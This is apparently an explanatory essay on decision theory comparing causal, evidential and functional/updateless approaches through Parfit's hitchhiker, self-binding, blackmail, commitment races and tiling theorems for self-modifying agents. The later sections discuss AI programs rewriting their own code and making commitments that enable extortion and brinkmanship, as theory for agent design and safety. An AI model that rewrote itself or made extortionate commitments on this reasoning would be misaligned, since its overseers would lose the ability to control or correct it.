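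Writers also disagree about which agents get "more utility." *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that EDT agents come out ahead in the smoking lesion problem because people who don't smoke are healthier on average. But adopting EDT doesn't remove a lesion. Suppose half the followers of each theory have the lesion, so half get cancer. With the usual payoffs, the EDT agents expect $500,000 and the FDT agents, who smoke, expect $501,000. The essay's claim is true only if people who follow EDT were less likely to have the lesion to begin with.

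The essay is more convincing when it says that defenders of each theory can define success in its favour. CDT agents do best if success means causing good outcomes, and EDT agents do best if it means acting in ways that are evidence of good outcomes. Someone who judges FDT by the results that depend on its procedure's output has already chosen the measure that FDT is designed to maximise.

### Judging a rule by its results

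Greene tries to justify a success standard without assuming FDT. He models it on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that good ways of forming beliefs are those that reliably lead to true ones. Likewise, he holds that rational ways of deciding are those that reliably lead to what the agent values, given what she believes. An agent with false beliefs may fail without being irrational, but if she repeatedly fails despite having accurate beliefs, her way of deciding is at fault.

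Greene contrasts this with starting from principles that seem obvious and then working out their consequences. Most decision theorists take it as obvious that an agent should choose whatever is best from the standpoint of the present. When the traveller who follows this principle dies in the desert, these theorists conclude that rational people sometimes do badly, but Greene thinks they should doubt the principle.

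Greene's replacement is "inceptive maximization", the rule that an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning. Since paying was the better plan before the driver decided, the traveller should carry it out in town. Greene still calculates expected value causally, so his dispute with CDT is about when to calculate it.

He argues that his concept of rationality can explain and predict what happens to people. If two agents have equally accurate beliefs, we can predict that the rational one will tend to do better. People who follow bad rules suffer for it, so he expects them to move towards rules that work, given enough time and a sufficiently varied environment. He counts this as progress in rationality.

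How much this matters depends on how common such situations are. Schwarz says that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise, and that to build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, he would give a CDT agent concern for others. Greene thinks it is common to face problems in which the agent already knows the prediction. Other people's forecasts of our future behaviour affect whether we get tenure, parole, a security clearance or a spouse.

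He also describes a case in which one person is both traveller and driver. A runner who normally does four laps can't face them today, so she promises herself that she will stop after three. The promise gets her out of the house only if she believes it. But after three laps, she would probably judge it best to run the fourth, and if she foresees this, she stays at home. She does better if she is someone who would stop at three, even though stopping will seem like a mistake to her at that point.

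Concern for others doesn't always remove the difficulty either. Greene imagines a utilitarian traveller, who wants the best outcome for everyone and has better plans for the $1,000 than the driver does. Once he is safe, he would do the most good by keeping the money, so a driver who foresees this leaves him behind. A utilitarian, like a selfish man, needs some further commitment to keeping his word.

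Greene's standard gives a clear answer in town, but a critic can accept his facts without accepting his use of the word "rational". Parfit never denied that some ways of deciding reliably produce better results, and he would call them useful dispositions. Showing that such dispositions exist and explain who prospers doesn't settle whether having them is what we mean by "rational" when we ask what the traveller should do. Success also varies with the environment. Schwarz points out that an engineer would be foolish to build an FDT agent for a world that punished FDT agents. Greene says that his way of measuring success isn't vulnerable to such hostile worlds.

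### Correcting a fault or accepting a useful one

In 2026 the two sides still disagreed about the same step. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions people should want to have, or how to program an AI, but denies that this makes it a theory of rational choice. Defenders of FDT replied that anyone can invent a world that punishes the followers of a particular theory, but that the hitchhiker's driver treats people differently only because of what they would do. They therefore think that losing in this case counts against a theory.

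In the same exchange, critics of CDT said that nobody would trust a CDT agent, and that it should therefore decide to follow FDT. A defender of CDT asked why the agent could make that decision but couldn't bind itself in some other way. If it can adopt FDT before others decide whether to trust it, adopting FDT is an act with good effects, and CDT already recommends it. This is a fair answer for a CDT traveller who has time to change, but it doesn't apply to a traveller who has always followed FDT, since he never has to adopt it.

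*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post from July 2026, proposes treating the reason to pay as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory. A philosopher could then accept the advice to pay without giving up CDT. One commenter rejected this compromise because it means conceding that "we should force our future selves to be irrational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account of rationality.

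Whether paying in town is rational or only being a payer is affects what advice to give, so the dispute is not just about the word "rational". In the discussion of an earlier post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, one participant argued that the debate is not mostly semantic, because a CDT agent able to modify itself would have an incentive to stop using CDT. Parfit's followers can accept that incentive and still call the change a useful fault.

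The two views differ for a traveller who reaches town without having bound himself or made up his mind. Parfit and MacAskill would say that keeping the money is rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares would tell him to pay. The views also differ over how long a change should last when a CDT traveller has made himself a payer. If his new disposition is only a useful fault, it would be best for him to lose it on arrival, provided that the driver could not have foreseen the loss. If the change corrected a fault, he has no reason to reverse it.

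Both sides advise a traveller in the desert who already follows a timeless procedure to stay as he is. Yudkowsky and Soares think he decides well. Parfit would say that he is disposed to act irrationally in town, but that it would be irrational to get rid of this disposition before the driver decides, because it is about to save his life.

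## When a timeless agent would still have reason to change itself

A timeless traveller gains nothing by changing himself if the driver responds only to what he would do, she can tell what that is, and he still wants the same things once he is in town. Any of these conditions can fail.

### Rewards for a way of thinking

Yudkowsky calls the case of the daughter and the two boxes the Alphabetical Box. The superintelligence spares her only if the agent actually chooses by alphabetical order. In *Timeless Decision Theory* he concedes that a human parent might be unable to save her, because people can't stop themselves from considering consequences.

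A program that can edit its own code could save the daughter by adding an exception. If it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on a certain date, it takes the box whose label comes first in the alphabet, without calculating anything. A timeless program needs this edit as much as any other program does, and Yudkowsky would think badly of a program that didn't make it.

He still doesn't count the problem against weighing consequences. He calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents counts against an agent's rationality. In the Alphabetical Box, two agents can take the same box and get different results, so the problem isn't decision-determined and therefore isn't fair. Newcomb's problem as Nozick first published it isn't decision-determined either, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin.

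A defender of CDT can use a different test of fairness, on which a problem is fair only if the outcome depends on acts the agent has already performed. The hitchhiker problem is then unfair too. On this view, the purpose of deciding is to choose acts by their effects, and a predictor who responds to the decision itself is like someone who rewards people for believing that the sky is green.

Yudkowsky answers with the hitchhiker. His driver would spend $20 on food and gas for the rescue and wants $100 in return. She has no opinion about how people ought to think. To her, travellers are like sealed boxes, some of which produce $100 when she takes them to town. She profits by telling these apart from the ones that produce nothing. She cares about the traveller's choice because of her own ordinary aims, whereas the superintelligence cares about alphabetical order only because the author of the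 problem says so.

This is a good reason to treat the hitchhiker as a test of rationality, but it doesn't justify excluding every problem in which the method of deciding matters, because people often care how others decide. A driver might prefer a passenger who pays without thinking about it, because she suspects that a calculating one will find a reason to cheat her over something else. She would then still care about behaviour, and a timeless agent can take into account what it would do in those other situations. But she might also just dislike the company of calculating people, which is an ordinary human preference. A timeless traveller who met enough drivers like her would have reason to stop calculating, even if the problem is unfair and his decision procedure isn't to blame.

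Formal work must also exclude environments that punish agents for staying as they are. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove that certain agents would not want to modify themselves, and they point out that no such proof could succeed if the environment could punish agents in this way. They would allow a penalty for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not a penalty for being written in C++ rather than Python.

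### Wanting something else later

A timeless procedure serves whatever goals the agent has when it chooses. If Ulysses follows one, hearing the Sirens will give him a new desire to steer towards them, and he will judge the possible outputs by that desire and turn the ship. He therefore has as much reason as anyone to have himself tied to the mast, or to block his ears so that his goals don't change. Yudkowsky notes that a purely mental resolution would also be enough here, because nobody else has to believe it. But the resolution has to be one that the song can't undo.

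The hitchhiker is better protected than Ulysses against a change in goals, because most of the goals he might acquire on the road also depend on his having been rescued. If he develops a craving for gambling and comes to value a $1,000 stake far more than he did in the desert, he will still pay unless he values keeping the money more than about 99% as much as his survival.

A more drastic change in his values could leave him stranded. Suppose he will undergo a religious conversion on the way and arrive caring only about how much money a certain temple receives. If he will never have anything to give except the $1,000 in his account, paying the driver leaves the temple with nothing. Refusing gives it an expected $10, since a refuser has a 1% chance of reaching town. He would therefore refuse, and the driver almost always foresees this and leaves him behind. But if he would also earn $50,000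 for the temple over the rest of his life, paying gives the temple an expected $49,500 and refusing only $510, so he pays.

A traveller who expects the first kind of conversion has a strong selfish reason to prevent it or to bind himself beforehand. His procedure can't do this for him, because after the conversion he will be using it to serve the temple.

Some reversals come only from what the agent has learned, even though they look like changes of goal. Yudkowsky gives an example based on the Allais paradox. Someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and a result above 34 ends the game with no prize. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize. One setting pays $2,400 for certain, and the other pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. Before the roll, many people prefer the larger prize, since a 33% chance of winning feels much like a 34% chance. After a roll of 34 or below, they prefer the certain $2,400.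 Someone who would pay a penny to follow each preference pays once to set the switch and again to set it back.

An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start and judges it by the original odds sets the switch to the larger prize and leaves it there. It doesn't need to bind itself, because it still wants what it wanted before the roll. The convert can't use this method, because he would judge policies by his new goal even if he used the original odds.

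### When the other side can't read the agent

A traveller may have a good procedure that the driver can't detect. Another of McClennen's games shows the harm this can do. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column then cooperates or exploits. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
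| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row does. Row knows this and plays safe, so each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome that pays 4 and 3. Column would gain by becoming someone who cooperates, but only if Row can tell. Yudkowsky points out that a private resolution might not reassure Row. Row would then still play safe, and Column would get 1 for cooperating, the worst result available.

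Row recognises Column's resolution with probability *s*. If Column resolves to cooperate whatever happens, the expected payoff is 3*s* + (1 − *s*), which is better than 2 only if *s* is above one half. Yudkowsky suggests a wiser resolution, to cooperate only if Row trusts. Its expected payoff is 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + *s*, so it is never worse than exploiting.

Suppose Column can buy a device that visibly prevents it from exploiting Row, but doing so reduces its payoff from 3 to 2.8. The device is better than even the wiser resolution whenever *s* is below 0.8. This is also true for a timeless Column. It would have cooperated without the device, but Row can't see that, so Column buys the device, which Row can see.

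*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on how AI systems might interact, defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the agent will follow through. Programs could try to establish that belief by showing one another their code, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that having to reveal a strategy or source code may be impractical. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), earlier research on games between programs that read each other's code found counterintuitive or unstable outcomes even with full transparency.

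A timeless program may gain by making itself simpler. Suppose an automated driver gives a lift only to programs it can prove would pay. A timeless program would pay, but its code is so complicated that the driver finds a proof only 30% of the time. If the program replaces the part of itself that handles payments with the short rule "pay whoever brought me to town", the driver finds a proof 99% of the time. At the usual stakes, the change is worth 0.69 × $999,000, or $689,310. The drawback, as with contracts, is that the short rule also pays a driver who robbed the program on the way.

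The simpler program behaves exactly as the complicated one would have behaved towards an honest driver, yet it gets more lifts, so the problem isn't decision-determined. It doesn't seem unfair in the way the Alphabetical Box is, because this driver doesn't care how a program thinks and would treat the two alike if she could read both. The same is true of Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. A timeless program that meets them has reason to rewrite itself as an exact copy, even if it already behaves as they do. Limits on what others can read are common, so this exception to the argument probably matters more than cases like the Alphabetical Box.

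### The highest price worth paying

The driver has so far asked for a fixed sum. If she can choose the price after reading the traveller, it might seem that she could charge him everything he has, because she knows he will pay.

The condition for paying to be the better policy was *p*(*V* − *c*) > *qV*, where *p* and *q* are a payer's and a refuser's chances of a lift. Rearranging it gives the highest price worth paying:

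*c* < *V*(1 − *q*/*p*)

With the standard numbers, the limit is about $989,899. At that price, a payer who reaches town keeps $10,101 of the value of his life. His overall expected value is $10,000, the same as a refuser's, so the driver gets the whole benefit of his being trustworthy.

A traveller who takes the price as given will pay anything below the limit. A driver who sees this can ask for $989,000, which leaves the traveller with an expected $10,890. A CDT traveller who minds breaking a promise as much as losing $1,100 does better, because he would never pay more than that. A driver who wants to be paid will ask him for slightly less than $1,100, which leaves the traveller with an expected $988,900 or so.

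But the timeless traveller is mistaken if he takes the price as given, because the price, like the lift, depends on his policy. If he knows how the driver sets her price, he should compare different limits on what he will pay. A policy of paying up to $989,000 brings him $10,890. If the rescue costs her $20 and she will accept any profit, a policy of paying up to $25 brings him 0.99 × $999,975, or about $989,975. His existing decision procedure leads him to adopt the low limit, so he doesn't need a new one.

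A timeless agent may still want a visible guarantee that he won't pay more than $25. A driver who can tell that he keeps his word may not be able to tell that he would let himself die rather than pay $26. If he had left home with only $25 in his account and no way to borrow, she would not need to judge his resolve. He would be unable to pay more, just as Ulysses was unable to go to the Sirens while tied to the mast.

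### Rescues and threats

A timeless agent uses the same comparison to decide to pay a rescuer and refuse a blackmailer. In the ordinary blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, paying costs the program $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million once the virus is out. Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly only 99% of the time. A program that would pay faces the demand 99% of the time and expects to lose $99 million, while one that would refuse faces it 1% of the time and expects to lose $1.5 million.

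Being known to pay attracts the driver's help, but it also attracts blackmail. The payment is two-thirds of the threatened damage, so refusing is the better policy if refusers are threatened less than two-thirds as often as payers. If a blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of how they would respond, refusing deters nothing, so a timeless program pays him and loses $50 million less than it would by refusing.

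The line between a rescue and a threat can be unclear. Imagine a driver who would take the traveller for free if she knew he would never pay, but who tells him that she will leave him unless he pays $500,000. She is offering a rescue but also threatening to withhold help that she would otherwise have given. The traveller can decide what to do without classifying the offer. He should refuse if she will respond to a policy of refusal by taking him for free, and pay if she has made it impossible for herself to back down.

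She therefore has a reason to make it impossible. The ability to bind oneself rescued the hitchhiker, but it also makes threats work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls such commitments "dual-use" for this reason and warns that they could enable extortion and brinkmanship.

### Racing to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides see this. Its agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about, since resisting would make things worse. It also gains by committing before the other side has learned about it. In the game of Chicken, two people drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw out their wheels, they crash.

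Suppose the driver can fix a price of $900,000 and the traveller can fix a limit of $1,000. If only one of them has done so, the other accepts that figure. If neither has, they settle halfway, at $450,500. If both have, he dies and she earns nothing. For simplicity, assume that they read each other perfectly once they meet and that the trip costs her nothing.

Before the traveller knows whether the driver has fixed her price, he does better by fixing his limit unless he thinks there is more than about an 82% chance that she has. The driver does better by fixing her price unless she is more than about 99.8% sure that he has fixed his limit. So both are likely to commit, and each would rather do so before finding out whether the other has. If the traveller first found out that the driver had committed, he would have to choose between paying $900,000 and dying.

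Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which each agent learns about the other as it thinks, not to clock time. A good predictor can respond today to a commitment that someone will make next year. This puts pressure on agents to commit after very little thought, when they are most likely to choose badly.

Agents can also clash when neither intends to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two that resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing $100, and the first agent's benefit is proportional to the money it gets, while the second's is proportional to the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent $66.67,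 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it $61.80. If the first agent insists on its Nash share and the second punishes any demand above $61.80, they will fight over a difference of less than $5.

Timeless agents have this problem too. Kokotajlo says going updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once." An ideal agent with unlimited computing power could work out its best policy at the start, but a real one has to decide how long to think before committing to a policy. A hitchhiker who is still thinking when a committed driver arrives may end up paying her price. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is serious, but he says he resolved to become updateless when he first learned of the idea and is now glad he couldn't really bind himself.

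The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could avoid being pushed around by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within four days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. He then made the weaker claim that his method would prevent disaster if the two sides' demands overlapped only slightly.

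Another approach is to restrict commitments in ways that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) on these restrictions, called "safe Pareto improvements". The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

### Whether an updateless agent would keep its procedure

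Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them over time, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Their simplest theorem covers UDT agents that choose a whole policy. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, they consider another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. They assume that outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, so the two policies have the same expected value. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent.

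This theorem formalizes the hitchhiker argument and has the same exceptions. The program with unreadable code violates the theorem's assumption about behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover the convert because it assumes an agent with the same goals throughout.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. The agent makes one enormous choice at the start, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. They therefore turn to the earlier version of UDT, which chooses its response to each observation separately and can have a reason to change itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice. Its memory is erased in between, but it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of pressing green on the other attempt is less than one third, it presses red.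 It would do better to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

They prove that this version also has no strict preference for rewriting itself when such coordination failures don't arise. In the most informative of these proofs, the agent knows what rule its later self will follow but not which acts the rule will select. They assume that each rewrite changes only one response and triggers no further rewrites, and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results mathematical sketches and have no such theorem for agents with realistic limits on computation.

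An agent that satisfied every assumption could still end up in a disastrous commitment race, because the theorem concerns expected value as judged by the agent's initial beliefs. If those beliefs favoured a rash demand, the agent will stand by it when it meets someone equally stubborn, and will see no reason to become more flexible.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* considers this worry from an agent designer's point of view. It grants that UDT tiles and needs no precommitments, but argues that an agent should learn about the world before it stops revising its beliefs. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he offers the agent $10. On heads, he gives it $1,000, but only if it would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, the expected value of turning down the $10 is $500, and the expected value of taking it is $5. Now suppose the designers already know the coin landed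 tails. A UDT agent that starts from beliefs formed before the toss will still turn down the $10, for the sake of an outcome its designers know didn't happen.

Such an agent doesn't want to change, but its designers have reason to wish they had built something else. According to the essay, a capable agent of another kind would make itself updateless only for future decisions, keeping what it has already learned. The essay proposes that designers either withhold the power of self-modification until the agent knows at least as much as they do, or build an agent that doesn't initially want to use it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests that consistency, taken to extremes, may also conflict with learning. If so, the fact that an agent would keep its procedure is weaker evidence that the procedure is good.
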